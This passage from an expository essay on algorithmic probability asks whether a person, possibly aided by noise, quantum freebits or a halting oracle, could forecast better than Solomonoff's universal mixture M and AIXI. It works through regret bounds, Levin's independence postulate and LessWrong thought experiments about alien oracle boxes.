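The inequality holds because the graph of minus the logarithm is convex, meaning that it curves upwards. The penalty for an average of two probabilities is therefore never more than the average of the two penalties. If Anna is equally likely to say 60% or 80%, the averaged forecast is 70%, and it beats her expected loss whether or not it rains:

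| Weather | Loss if she says 60% | Loss if she says 80% | Her expected loss | Loss of saying 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.737 | 0.322 | 0.529 | 0.515 |
| dry | 1.322 | 2.322 | 1.822 | 1.737 |

By dominance, M's total loss is at most Anna's expected total loss plus the length of the shortest program for the averaged predictor. That program has to encode the odds of the noise but not the outcome of each toss, so the outcomes add nothing to the bound.

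Some noise lasts, as when Anna randomly wakes up on New Year's Day as either an optimist or a pessimist and stays that way until December. Because we average over whole sequences, the averaged predictor starts with equal weights on the two moods and shifts towards whichever has forecast better, while Anna keeps the mood she started with.

Anna could still get lucky, but her chance of finishing more than 20 bits beyond M's bound is less than one in a million. This is because, on any fixed sequence, the ratio H*ᵣ*(*x*)/H̄(*x*) averages 1 over the noise, and a nonnegative quantity with average 1 has probability at most 2^(−*k*) of reaching 2^*k*.

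All of this assumes that the noise is independent of the weather. If the random firing in Anna's brain tracked tomorrow's rain, it would be a private source of information, which premise 2 already excludes.

### Odds that no program can compute

If *p* is uncomputable, however, the 1956 theorem shows that a machine with a random device can print sets that no ordinary machine can. One of the example machines gives an idea of how this works. It finds the proportion of 1s in the first 100 tosses and prints its first binary digit, then prints the second binary digit of the proportion in the first 10,000 tosses, and so on. The proportion approaches *p* as the number of tosses grows, so the machine gradually extracts *p*'s digits, though it needs a trillion tosses to reach the sixth.

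Almost all real numbers are uncomputable, so if a particular synapse has a fixed chance of passing on a signal, we have no obvious reason to expect that chance to be a computable number. If it isn't, the averaged predictor would depend on an uncomputable number and might not be in M's class, in which case the dominance proof wouldn't cover Anna.

To see how much M would lose, take a coin that lands heads with an uncomputable probability θ, and a forecaster who somehow always gives heads exactly that probability. M doesn't contain this forecaster. But it does contain Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *h* heads in *n* tosses. Multiplying these forecasts together shows that the rule gives any particular sequence with *h* heads a probability of

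$$\frac{1}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1}{\binom{n}{h}}$$

where the last denominator is the number of sequences of *n* tosses with *h* heads. Under the true θ, those sequences are all equally likely and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so each has a probability of at most 1 divided by that number. Laplace's rule therefore gives every sequence at least 1/(*n* + 1) of its true probability, and its regret is at most log₂(*n* + 1). For a million tosses, that is 20 bits.

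The regret on typical sequences is only about half as large. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* bounds the expected regret by ½ log₂ *n* plus a term that depends on θ. For *n* = 1,000,000, the first term is 9.97 bits, and with θ near 0.7 the whole bound is 9.8 bits. M's regret is at most this plus a constant, the length of a short program for Laplace's rule. Even the forecaster who knows θ exactly loses about 881,000 bits over the million tosses, because individual tosses can't be predicted.

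A million tosses determine θ only to within about one part in a thousand, so knowing its later digits hardly improves forecasts of those tosses. After *n* tosses, only about the first ½ log₂ *n* binary digits of θ matter. The number of tosses has to quadruple for the regret to grow by one bit.

Hutter points out that an average over all possible biases is computable even if the true bias is not. M can't do much worse than that average. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes more broadly that if any computable predictor does well in an uncomputable environment, so does M.

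We can treat an uncomputable synapse in Anna's head in the same way. In the program that simulates her, we replace it with one that fires with the probability given by Laplace's rule, based on its record so far. The program then assigns every possible record of *N* outcomes (firing or not firing) at least 1/(*N* + 1) times its true probability, and the same factor applies to the averaged forecasts. This adds at most log₂(*N* + 1) bits to M's regret, which is about 31 bits for one outcome per second over 80 years.

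A brain has an enormous number of synapses, and if each has its own uncomputable odds, including them all could make the program enormously longer. But the added length has little to do with uncomputability. Computable odds with no short description would also have to be included to whatever precision affects her forecasts, and they would add about as much.

### Numbers with endless digits

A single number can encode the answers to infinitely many questions. Suppose the strength of one connection in Anna's brain is a number between 0 and 1 whose *i*th binary digit is 1 if the *i*th program halts and 0 if it doesn't. To read the digits, her brain doubles the number and checks whether the result has reached 1. If it has, the digit is 1, and her brain subtracts 1 before doubling again. If it hasn't, the digit is 0. With perfect precision, her brain could use this connection as a halting oracle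 to find out whether any given program halts.

Noise makes the scheme fail. If the strength of the connection varies randomly by one part in a million, she can read only the first 20 binary digits. Doubling the number doesn't help, since it also doubles the error. Her brain could average many independent readings, but a million readings reduce the error only a thousandfold, which gives ten more digits. This is the same ½ log₂ *n* as before, because each noisy reading is like tossing a coin whose odds depend on the hidden number. To read 100 digits, she would need about 10⁴⁸ readings.

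The endless digits may also not exist. The Bekenstein limit allows a brain only finitely many distinguishable states. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, makes the related point that people who hope continuous quantities make a brain impossible to copy have to deal with the apparent breakdown of continuity at the Planck scale, the tiny distances where current theories of space stop working. Without endless digits, only a finite table of probabilities remains, and averaging or Laplace's rule can handle those.

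The doubling procedure is also a simple example of chaos, the growth of small errors that makes long-range weather forecasts unreliable. Two starting numbers that differ only in their tenth digit give results that differ in the first digit after nine doublings. The rule is still computable, so a program given the first thousand digits can follow the system for about a thousand steps.

Unmeasured digits behave like coin tosses, so we can average over them. Aaronson notes that the Earth's weather is chaotic, yet we can arguably give very well-calibrated probabilities for it.

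### Quantum events in the brain

Standard quantum mechanics assigns probabilities to the results of measurements. If the starting state and the constants in the equations are computable, so are the probabilities. We may not know the constants exactly, and Aaronson says that nobody can calculate the exact chance that even a single radioactive atom will decay in a given period. But a constant with unknown digits is much like a coin with an unknown bias, so it needn't make M's predictions much worse.

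Quantum randomness can let a brain produce sequences that no algorithm can, but it doesn't help the brain forecast. An endless run of quantum coin tosses is uncomputable for the same reason as the output of the machine that copies its random tape. Even for finite strings, Levin observes in *Forbidden Information* that no algorithm can generate long strings that resist compression to half their length, while "a set of dice does a perfect job". But if Anna looks at a Geiger counter before forecasting rain, the averaged version of her does at least as well as she can expect to. If she has to predict the quantum coin tosses themselves, neither she nor M can expect to do better than saying 1/2.

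In a discussion of free will, Aaronson imagines a robot that takes its random numbers from decaying nuclei. He doubts that anyone would say the robot had lost its free will if we replaced the nuclei with a pseudorandom simulation, a program whose output looks random. If the robot also forecast the weather, we would have no reason to expect its forecasts to get worse.

Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff connect consciousness with the collapse of quantum states inside neurons. Penrose proposes that this collapse follows an uncomputable law rather than happening by chance, as in standard physics. Such a law could put H outside M's class even after averaging.

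Establishing this would take a well-tested theory of quantum collapse with uncomputability built into its equations. Experiments that found long-lived quantum states in neurons would make the proposal more plausible, but they wouldn't show that the brain does more than an ordinary quantum computer, which computes the same functions as a Turing machine. Aaronson is "exceedingly reluctant" to put uncomputable powers into the laws of physics. Even if Penrose is right, the uncomputable answers could break the inclusion only if they were relevant to what Anna forecasts, as with any other uncomputable insight.

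### Freebits

Averaging over noise requires probabilities for the noise. Economists use the term *Knightian uncertainty* for cases where nobody has a reliable way to assign them. For example, a bank might say that a borrower's chance of defaulting is between 0.1 and 0.3 and refuse to be more precise. Strict Bayesians reply that the bank hasn't finished its analysis. Aaronson answers that Bayes' rule explains how to update a starting opinion but doesn't determine which opinion to start with.

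Aaronson then asks where in physics such uncertainty could come from, and suggests the state of the universe at the Big Bang. The laws of physics describe how that state changes, but no known law fixes what it was, or even gives odds for it. Some of the original quantum bits, which he calls *freebits*, may have survived undisturbed until now. In his picture, a freebit might reach somebody's brain and determine whether a neuron fires. If so, nobody could predict the resulting decision, even probabilistically and with unlimited technology.

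The bits have to be quantum because of the no-cloning theorem, which rules out any procedure for copying an unknown quantum state. A clever enough observer could read an ordinary hidden bit without disturbing it, whereas measuring a quantum bit reveals only a little about its state and destroys the rest. Aaronson says he remains sceptical of the picture. He claims only that it is sensible and falsifiable. It would be wrong if people turned out to be as predictable as computers with random-number generators.

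Freebits would make Anna harder to predict. In Aaronson's definition, a predictor may watch and question her for as long as it needs, without destroying her. It must then give probabilities for all her responses to whatever happens later, and these must be close to the probabilities a godlike intelligence would give if it knew her exact physical state. Aaronson calls people "mechanistic" if predictors can achieve any desired accuracy for people in general, and "free" if they can't.

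Predicting *as* Anna does doesn't require M to scan her brain. Suppose that *m* freebits affect her forecasts over some period, and that we can summarise each one's effect as a 0 or a 1. For each of the 2^*m* possible strings of freebits, the mixture already contains a program that consists of a simulation of Anna followed by that string. The no-cloning theorem prevents anyone from finding out in advance which program matches her, but the inclusion argument doesn't require anyone to know. M's regret against her is at most the length of the simulation plus about *m* bits.

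But this bound grows with every freebit she uses. If one freebit affects each day's rain forecast, the bound grows by one bit a day. That makes it useless, because always forecasting 1/2 loses only one bit a day. So premise 1 might be false for a person with an endless supply of freebits. No single finite program would match her forecasts, and there would be no special reason to choose any one average over her noise to represent her.

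To see whether Anna would ever get ahead of M, we can count strings of freebits without assigning them odds. For any fixed sequence of weather, the argument about luck shows that fewer than one in a million of the 2^*m* strings would put her more than 20 bits ahead of a program that weights all the strings equally. Aaronson's picture doesn't let us treat this fraction as a probability and dismiss the case as unlikely, as a strict Bayesian would, because it has no odds for the universe's starting state. It leaves open that the state contained freebits that happen to agree with the weather in Anna's home town. She would then have private information about the weather, and premise 2 would fail. We couldn't make the comparison fair by giving AIXI a copy of her freebits, but AIXI could still listen to her forecast each morning.

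Aaronson also considers the objection that M leaves no room for freebits, because a person's decisions must be either predictable by M or random in every meaningful sense. He replies that there is a third category, strings that mathematicians call *sophisticated*. We can try to split the shortest description of a string into a pattern and a list of accidents. The description is nearly all pattern for the digits of π and nearly all accident for coin tosses. In a sophisticated string, the pattern takes almost as many bits to describe as the string itself contains. These strings don't help his case much, since constructing them takes an uncomputable process.

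His main reply is that M may not have time to learn to predict a person. Before M finds the right program for someone, it may make about as many serious mistakes as the program has bits. Suppose that 10¹⁴ bits, about one per synapse, were enough to describe a brain, which he thinks is too low. Spread over 80 years, this is about 40,000 bits per second, more than enough for M to keep making serious mistakes throughout the person's life. This is a good objection to the idea that M would soon predict what Anna will do next. For the inclusion argument, it is a reason to expect K(H) to be very large, and it would apply equally if she had no freebits.

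### Levin's independence postulate

Each of the more exotic proposals would help Anna most if her brain contained information about which programs halt. Levin proposes a general principle that would rule this out.

He measures the information that two strings share by how many bits we save by describing them together:

$$I(a:b)=K(a)+K(b)-K(a,b)$$

The mutual information between two unrelated novels is close to zero, while between two copies of the same novel it is nearly the length of the novel's shortest description. Levin proved that processing a string, whether deterministically, randomly or both, can't create information about a chosen target, except for a small constant. Coin tosses can create *k* bits of it by luck, but the chance of that is about 2^(−*k*).

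A natural target is Ω, the probability that a universal machine halts when we feed it coin tosses as its program. If we knew the first *n* binary digits of Ω, we could decide whether any program of up to *n* bits halts. We would run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−ℓ) to a total whenever a program of length ℓ halted. Once the total reached the number given by the known digits, any program of up to *n* bits that was still running would never halt, because halting would push the total above Ω.

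The independence postulate covers any sequence X that we can define with an *n*-bit mathematical statement, and any sequence Y that we can locate in the physical world with *k* bits of directions. It states that

$$I(X:Y)<k+n+c$$

where *c* is a small constant. Suppose that a formal definition of Ω takes 2,000 bits. Directions of 200 bits are enough to pick out any cubic millimetre of the Earth at any second in its history, and anything written there. So no notebook on Earth contains more than about 2,200 bits of information about Ω, plus the constant. Anna could fill one with a million quantum coin tosses, but not with the first million digits of Ω.

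The Church-Turing thesis can't exclude that second notebook, because its contents are finite and so some program prints them. *Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate* (2022) derives a version of the physical Church-Turing thesis that applies to finite records. Under this version, if a sequence is easy to locate in the physical world, its shortest program can't be much longer than its shortest mathematical definition. The first million digits of Ω have a short definition but no program much shorter than a million bits, so they can't be easy to locate.

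Levin was arguing against Gödel's hope that mathematicians could settle every question by recognising new axioms. He proved that any method that answers all *n*-bit yes-or-no questions consistently with ordinary arithmetic must contain nearly *n* bits of information about a number like Ω. If the postulate holds, no such method exists in the physical world, whether it uses machines, dice or insight. A halting oracle can reduce a forecaster's loss on a weather record only by roughly as many bits as the record shares with Ω. Under the postulate, then, even a person with a perfect oracle would gain little from it on records that are easy to locate.

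The evidence for the postulate is indirect. Levin argues that science explains complicated processes by reducing them to simpler ones, which are either deterministic or random, and he proves that neither kind creates information about a target. Quantum amplitudes differ somewhat from probabilities, but he doubts that new physics will provide such information. He grants that this information might have an elementary source that nobody could explain in simpler terms.

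*Deep $\Pi^0_1$ Classes* (2014) points out that Levin doesn't fully specify what "located in the physical world" means, which also leaves some room for argument. *Some Implications of the Independence Postulate for Physics* (2023) finds a conflict with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch. In a few branches, quantum coin tosses would spell out a long stretch of the halting sequence, the list of which programs halt. The paper's simplest remedy is to accept that the postulate fails in those branches. It finds a harder conflict with constructor theory, a proposal to state all of physics in terms of which tasks are possible. If creating a long stretch of the halting sequence is a possible task, the postulate is false, and if it is impossible, constructor theory's definition of information has to change.

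Levin compares the postulate to the impossibility of generating power from uniform heat, and describes it as unprovable but "supported by proven arguments".

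## Can a person exploit an uncomputable world better than AIXI?

Levin's postulate could be false, and the physical world could contain a working halting oracle while people remain computable. AIXI predicts with a mixture of programs, and no program matches a halting oracle on every question. A person might study the oracle, come to believe that it works, and benefit from that belief.

### The aliens' black box

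*is induction unformalizable?* (Dai, 2005) presents this objection as a story. Aliens tell us that the laws of physics aren't computable, and they sell boxes that answer one question about halting per hour. They give us a free sample that nobody is allowed to open. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong, so many people want to buy one. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses a universal prior over programs, so it assigns zero probability to the box being a halting oracle and attributes the sample's correct answers to chance.

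The zero is correct for a box that answers every possible question correctly. Its answers would form an endless sequence that no program prints, and M's probability for the first *n* answers shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. One reader, Moshe Looks, suggested that the AI could still believe in a box that handles all programs up to some huge size S. Dai replied that the AI would give this a probability of only about 2^(−S), because answering all those questions amounts to knowing the first S binary digits of Ω. A person's probability would level off at some positive value, however large S became.

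Dai's figure is right, but it is a weaker objection to AIXI than it seems. Suppose people ask about programs in a fixed order, shortest first, and that *h* of the first N programs halt. A program that contains N and *h* can work out all N answers by running the N programs in parallel until *h* of them have halted, because the rest never will. Since *h* is between 0 and N, writing it down takes only about log₂ N bits.

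The box answers about 877,000 questions in a century at one question per hour. If we round N up to 2²⁰, which is easy to describe, *h* takes about 20 bits. So M loses at most about 20 bits, plus the length of a short program, over a century of correct answers. Dai's number comes from the same calculation. There are about 2^S programs of up to S bits, so M loses roughly S bits over roughly 2^S answers, which is almost nothing per answer.

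This means AIXI predicts the box's answers much better than people do. For example, the unfinished search for BB(6) includes about 33 billion machines, and the number of them that halt takes 35 bits to write down. If the rest of the program takes 500 bits, M can give a probability of 1/2 or less to at most 535 of the box's 33 billion answers, because each such answer adds at least one bit to M's log loss, which can't exceed 535 bits in total. Anna may be certain that the box is genuine, but she can't work out from that whether its next answer will be "halts" or "never halts".

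### Using the box without believing in it

People would want the box because its answers imply other facts. Anna could ask it about the 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. If the box outputs "never halts", she can confidently predict that nobody will ever find a counterexample.

Anna's method takes the box's answer from the shared history and turns it into a probability. A program can do that, although no program could have produced the answer. Her method therefore belongs to M's class, and M's regret against her is at most K(H). The program for H contains her way of using the box but none of the box's answers. It only has to forecast as if those answers were reliable, without stating that the box is an oracle, and it gains weight whenever they turn out to be reliable.

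The LessWrong thread *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* tries to save the objection with a thought experiment in which the aliens sell us a sheet of paper listing what they claim are the first 1,000 binary digits of Ω. We verify a few digits quickly and a few more over the next generations. One participant argued that M would still give each remaining digit only a 50% chance of being correct, whereas people would trust the sheet more with each match.

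The 50% is wrong for any digit that somebody will verify. The sheet is part of what AIXI has observed, and a very short program predicts that the next verified digit will match the one on the sheet. Each match gains this program one bit over random guessing. The participant has a better case for digits that nobody ever verifies. Anna may correctly believe that the 900th digit on the sheet is right, while M only assigns probabilities to future observations. But log loss scores only observations, so if none ever depends on the 900th digit, her belief can be more accurate than anything in M without improving her score.

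### An orb that emits Chaitin's constant

A dialogue on LessWrong replaces the box with an orb that floats around the solar system and emits the digits of Chaitin's constant, Ω, the probability that a universal machine halts when its program comes from coin tosses. The dialogue compares a human with a forecaster who uses M, and we can take the human to be Anna.

Anna calculates the first two decimal digits herself, and they match the orb's. This is a little surprising, because two random digits would match with probability 1/100. Somebody who expected random digits has therefore lost log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits.

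Anna now believes she knows what the orb is, but she still can't predict its later digits, because she is computable and Ω isn't. Nobody can compress Ω's first *n* binary digits by more than a fixed number of bits, so M's total loss on them is at least *n* − *c* for some constant *c*. By dominance, Anna's loss is at least *n* − *c* − K(H). Even if her theory is right, then, the digits must look random to her, and she can never get more than a fixed number of bits ahead of someone who gives each decimal digit a probability of 1/10.

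M is a weighted average of forecasts by programs, none of which can compute Ω. Calculating that average takes a halting oracle, which can compute Ω, but this doesn't help AIXI here because the average includes only the programs' forecasts.

Finally, Anna uses the orb to predict which theorems mathematicians will prove, and the mathematicians later confirm her predictions. This works in principle, and M can do the same. The method, described earlier, uses the first *n* binary digits of Ω to decide which programs of up to *n* bits halt. This takes at least as long as the longest run of any such program that halts, and that time grows faster than any computable function of *n*. With 100 decimal digits, or about 332 bits, Anna would never finish. AIXI has no time limit, so the orb would be more useful to AIXI than to her.

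### Two orbs and the charge of coincidence

Some readers of the dialogue doubted that M could learn to use the orb at all. They thought M would notice that the digits had predicted theorems so far, but would treat this as a coincidence and give no special weight to the possibility that it would continue.

To check this reply, suppose a second orb emits the same digits as the first, always one minute later. A program that treats the orbs as unrelated loses log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, on each digit from each orb. A program that gives the first orb's ten possible digits equal probability and copies the result for the second loses 3.32 bits per digit on the first orb and nothing on the second. If the copying program is 40 bits longer, it overtakes the other after 13 digits from the second orb, and its lead then grows by 3.32 bits with each further digit. M's predictions can't keep treating the matches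 as a coincidence, because a computable method that uses them predicts better.

This argument has a gap, because dominance limits only M's *total* loss on both orbs. M might in principle do slightly better than chance on the first orb and lose the gain on the second. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore et al., 2011) studies this kind of case, where part of a sequence follows a computable rule and the rest has no structure. It shows that M detects any such rule if we rescale its forecasts to sum to one. Without the rescaling, M can fail to predict some very simple patterns. So the reply to the charge of coincidence is correct for the rescaled version, but dominance alone doesn't prove it.

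### An oracle in view and an oracle in the head

In all of these cases, AIXI receives the oracle's output as soon as Anna does. The regret bound then holds whatever the oracle outputs, because the proof works for any sequence of observations and requires only that H be a computable function of them.

If the oracle is instead in Anna's head, AIXI can't see its output. In 2009, Dai suggested that a person who could "start thinking uncomputable thoughts" might beat Solomonoff's prior, M. Anna certainly would on the sequence from his counterexample about correct guesses, where each new bit is the one M considers less likely, so M loses at least one bit at every step. If the oracle tells Anna each bit in advance, she gives it probability 1 and loses nothing. M's regret relative to her is then at least *n* bits after *n* steps, so no constant limits it.

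(An ordinary halting oracle computes M's forecasts to any precision but can't always recognise an exact tie. It can still produce a sequence on which M's total loss over *n* steps falls short of *n* bits by less than a hundredth of a bit.)

A world that always produces the outcome to which M assigns the lowest probability is contrived, but the orb is an equally good example. A halting oracle lets one compute Ω to any number of digits by asking whether the running total of halting programs ever exceeds a given fraction. So if Anna has the oracle in her head, she can predict the orb perfectly, while M loses about 3.32 bits on each digit forever.

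| What they predict | Where the halting oracle is | How far Anna can get ahead of M |
|---|---|---|
| The orb's digits | There isn't one | At most K(H) bits |
| The orb's digits | In a box that both can see | At most K(H) bits |
| The orb's digits | In Anna's head | About 3.32 bits per digit, without limit |
| Weather from a computable process with probabilities μ | In Anna's head | At most K(μ) bits on average |

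We can describe Anna's success with the orb in two ways. If the oracle is part of her, then H is uncomputable and premise 1 fails. If it is an instrument she consults, then H may be computable, but she has a private source of information and premise 2 fails. The inclusion argument doesn't apply in either case.

### Can we count uncomputable intuitions as part of the environment?

The dialogue's author thought that even uncomputable intuitions would not give people an advantage, because we could treat the intuitions as part of the environment and M would learn to exploit them.

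That is true only if the intuitions reach AIXI in time. Suppose Anna says each of the orb's digits aloud a minute before it appears. Her announcements then serve as the first of two orbs, and M soon learns to predict the orb by copying them. M still loses 3.32 bits per digit, but almost all of that loss comes from Anna's announcements, which it can't predict. If we score only the forecasts of the orb, Anna has no lasting advantage.

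If Anna keeps her forecasts to herself until the digit has appeared, they don't help M predict it. If AIXI saw her win a thousand bets on sealed forecasts, M would assign a high probability to her winning the next one, but that still wouldn't reveal which digit comes next. So AIXI can use her uncomputable intuitions as part of its environment only if she expresses them before the event they concern.

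Dai also suggested that an agent might remedy this by building or acquiring a hypercomputer of its own. The two together would act like an agent with an uncomputable prior. This would turn a hidden oracle into one AIXI could observe. Anna's advantage would last only as long as AIXI had no such device and couldn't see hers.

### Could anyone recognise a true oracle?

The original objection assumed that people could find out that the box was a halting oracle. Suppose instead that the aliens' box is a fake that runs each program for some enormous number of steps, T, and outputs "never halts" if the program is still running. The fake is computable, and its answers differ from a true oracle's only for programs that halt after more than T steps.

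A tester could catch the box with a program that counts to a number larger than T and stops, because we know without running the program that it halts. So the aliens improve the box to also search for proofs in a formal system F, up to some huge length, and say "halts" if it finds a proof that the program halts. A tester who knows F and the length limit can catch this box too, with a program that searches all proofs below the limit for one showing that the program itself halts. If it finds one, it loops forever, and otherwise it halts. If F proves only truths, no such proof exists, so the program halts and the box wrongly says that it doesn't.

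The aliens can respond with a stronger system or a longer search. Every impostor fails some test, but for any finite set of tests, some impostor passes them all, such as one that stores the right answers in a table.

Timothy Chow (2004) continued the story in *Re: Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list. Other extraterrestrials arrive and tell us that the sellers are charlatans who monitored our mathematics and built in the answers we could check. They offer an ordinary computer, 10¹⁰⁰ times more powerful than ours. Chow saw no real difference between believing one set of visitors and believing the other.

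Hal Finney (2005), in *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, worried about a less extreme impostor. If we test the box on problems we have already solved, a somewhat more powerful computer would pass. We could instead use problems we can't solve but whose solutions we can check quickly. However, the aliens may have found a fast method for solving all such problems, which would exist if P equals NP, an unsolved question. Dai (2005), in a reply under the same title, pointed out that we could ask the box to search for a proof that P equals NP or that it doesn't. We could also choose a solution at random and build a hard problem around it, so that only we know the answer in advance. These tests would show that the box is powerful, but not that its power is unlimited.

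Testing can go further than one might expect, as Chow explained in *Re: Crystal Ball Theory/more* (2004). If the question is whether a program halts within 10¹⁰⁰ steps, a powerful box can supply a proof that we need to check in only a few random places, and an impostor would almost certainly fail the check. But Chow doubted that any finite proof of this kind could show that a program *never* halts.

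The logician Harvey Friedman (2004), replying under the same title, was more optimistic. He imagined a testing programme run by the US government. Mathematicians agree on a hard type of statement about a number *n*, where each statement is equivalent to the claim that a certain small program never halts. Officials pick 100-digit binary numbers at random and offer prizes for settling the resulting statements. People take about a century on average to win each prize, using some of the deepest mathematics ever done. After about 100 trials, the box has been right every time.

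This would be strong evidence that the box is reliable on the kind of statement people tested, since a box that was wrong about 5% of them would have only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 random tests. But there are only 2¹⁰⁰ such statements, so a table could hold all the answers. Friedman rules this out by adding that no circuit small enough to fit into the Milky Way could answer them correctly. He notes that the story then seems to prove that human intelligence goes beyond any deterministic computer, since people solved every case they tried. But if people were computable, a simulation of Earth's mathematicians would presumably be a circuit of the kind he excludes. The story therefore assumes people whom no ordinary computer could imitate, and gives us no reason to think that we are like them.

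Learning how a supposed halting oracle works might settle more than testing it. A message titled *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"* grants that it would be "another matter" if the aliens explained how their machine worked. Anatoly Vorobey had already discussed this with Joe Shipman in *Church-Turing hypothesis* (1998). Shipman thought we could prove a device correct within a mathematical theory of physics, as we do with ordinary computers. Vorobey replied that with ordinary computers we prove something about an algorithm, not the device. A halting oracle has no algorithm, so our confidence in it would have to rest on the physical theory alone.

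Believing in the box would improve people's predictions little, though this doesn't show that they would be wrong to believe in it. Computable impostors would pass whatever tests convince Anna, and M contains all of those impostors. Some have limits that are easy to describe but far beyond anything humanity could ever check. A forecaster who relies on such an impostor expects the same results as a believer from every test that anyone will carry out. Ben Goertzel made a similar point in reply to Dai's original story, arguing that a finite mind should give "this is uncomputable" and "this is uncomputable with my resources" the same probability because no evidence it could understand would distinguish them.

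### Berry's paradox and the search for a wider prior

If M's class leaves out halting oracles, we could add them by replacing Turing machines with machines that have a halting oracle. But Dai saw in 2005 that the new prior would still give zero probability to a box that solves the halting problem for the new machines. He had earlier proposed weighting each object by the length of its shortest description in the language of set theory. This covers every level of oracle that set theory can describe, but it excludes a device that decides the truth of every statement in set theory.

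By 2009, he had an argument that no prior could include everything. It resembles Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest whole number not definable in under twelve words", a phrase that seems to define the number in ten. For any probability distribution P over finite strings, let *x* be the alphabetically first string whose probability is below 1/3↑↑↑3, where 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. We have just described *x* in one sentence. A prior that favours whatever has a short description should give *x* a fairly high probability, but P gives it almost none. Since this holds for any P, no probability distribution over finite strings is such a prior.

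For a prior like M, the argument depends on the difference between describing a string and computing it. To find *x*, we would have to establish that its probability is below the threshold, but our estimates of that probability can only rise, and a later estimate could always exceed the threshold. So *x* has a short definition but no short program, and M is only guaranteed to favour strings with short programs.

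Abram Demski, whose doubts about Solomonoff's prior had prompted the thread, asked whether the argument had to assume that description length alone determines probability. Dai answered with a version based on dominance. For each whole number *n*, let *x*ₙ be the first string with P(*x*ₙ) < 1/3↑↑↑*n*. A new distribution P′ gives each *x*ₙ probability 1/3^*n* and multiplies P's probabilities for all other strings by a constant so that the total is 1.

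At *n* = 2, P′ gives *x*₂ a probability of 1/9, while P gives it less than 1/7,625,597,484,987, so P's loss on that string is about 40 bits greater. At *n* = 3, the denominator in P's bound is a power tower of about 7.6 trillion threes. P's regret against P′ has no upper bound, so P doesn't dominate P′.

The logician Alfred Tarski arranged languages in a hierarchy, where each level can express truths about the levels below but not about itself. If we can define P at level L, we can define P′ at level L + 1 or lower. Every definable prior therefore fails to dominate some other prior at most one level up, and a mixture over a larger class only changes which priors it fails to dominate.

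Finney had already argued, in response to the 2005 version, that we should keep the ordinary universal prior and deny that halting oracles are possible, because there are infinitely many kinds of oracle and any stopping point among them would be arbitrary. But we can keep the prior without denying that halting oracles are possible, because M's regret bound also holds in worlds with oracles.

Yudkowsky defended M on the grounds that it beats any computable distribution. Demski objected that other uncomputable distributions dominate M and so have the same merit, and he wanted to keep looking for a better prior. His example was a prior devised by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Roughly, it is built from programs that can revise what they have printed, as long as each symbol eventually stops changing. Such a program can print Ω by improving its estimate forever. A forecaster using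 this prior would lose only a finite number of bits on the orb, and so would do far better there than AIXI.

The drawback is that, unlike M's forecasts, Schmidhuber's prior can't be approximated even in the limit. Demski suggested a partial substitute that counts only programs whose output provably settles. He later conceded that no prior we can approximate by computation strictly dominates M. He still hoped for a prior with other advantages, such as explicitly recognising a halting oracle when the evidence is good enough. That might matter for understanding the world, or in the betting games Dai later devised.

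Dai's argument shows that no prior can keep up with every definable rival, but a comparison with Anna needs only a prior that keeps up with her. If she is computable, M is enough. If she has a halting oracle in her head, we can give the same oracle to every program in the mixture, and the dominance proof still holds. The enlarged mixture includes her, so its regret against her has a fixed limit, and she would need a stronger oracle to exceed it.

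## Does predicting as well as a person mean deciding as well?

The regret bound compares the probabilities that M and a person give. People usually want forecasts so they can make decisions, and two nearly equal probabilities can lead to opposite decisions.

In Dai's sequence from 2009, an opponent with a halting oracle always produces the bit to which M assigns the lower probability. Suppose players have to guess the next bit in each of 1,000 rounds. A player who always guesses the bit that M makes more probable is wrong all 1,000 times. If a second player always guesses 0 and a third always guesses 1, exactly one of those two is wrong in each round, so the better of them makes at most 500 mistakes.

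Now score the same rounds by log loss, and suppose that a program that always gives a probability of 1/2 is 10 bits long.

| Player | Wrong guesses | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|
| M | 1,000 | between 1,000 and 1,010 bits |
| The better of "always 0" and "always 1" | at most 500 | infinite, if it is certain of each guess and ever wrong |
| A fair coin | about 500 | 1,000 bits |

When M gives the actual bit a probability of 1/2 − δ, it loses at least 2.88δ bits more than the coin does. M can lose only 10 bits more than the coin in total, so the δs sum to at most about 3.5, however long the game lasts. Over 1,000 rounds, M's probability for the actual bit therefore averages at least 0.4965. A guess of 0 or 1 doesn't show how close this is to 1/2, because a player who is 50.3% sure of a 1 and one who is 99% sure both say "1".

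### When good forecasts do lead to good decisions

Yudkowsky wasn't troubled by the 1,000 mistakes. He compared the sequence to a game where a player chooses between two doors, one hiding a lady and the other a tiger, and the environment always places them so that one particular method of choosing fails. Nearly any other method, such as "always choose the door on the right", would do better. He thought guarantees about forecasts should generally carry over to decisions in environments that aren't rigged against a particular method, and he asked for a more natural counterexample.

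For computable worlds, he was right. Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, quote a bound for someone who uses a mixture like M to make decisions that each cost between 0 and 1. If a process in the mixture generates the data, the expected total cost is at most

$$L+2\sqrt{Lk}+2k$$

L is the expected loss of an informed decision-maker, who knows the true process, and *k* is the complexity of that process in units of about 1.44 bits. Suppose the process has a 20-bit program, so *k* is 13.9, and the informed decision-maker makes 300,000 mistakes in a million rounds. The mixture M then makes at most about 4,100 more, an increase of 1.4%. Anna can't expect to beat the informed decision-maker, so in such a world she can't expect to decide much better than M.

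This bound doesn't apply to Dai's opponent because no program describes that opponent. The opponent also has to determine M's guess independently of who is playing. If it instead waited for the player's answer and output the other bit, a one-line program would describe it and every player would lose every round. Someone who always said 0, for example, would see only 1s.

### Randomised guessing

M can hedge by giving a probability near 1/2, but a player who must name a bit can hedge only by sometimes naming 0 and sometimes 1. Learning theorists use this kind of hedging in *prediction with expert advice*, where a player sees many experts' recommendations each round and tries to do nearly as well as the best expert on any sequence.

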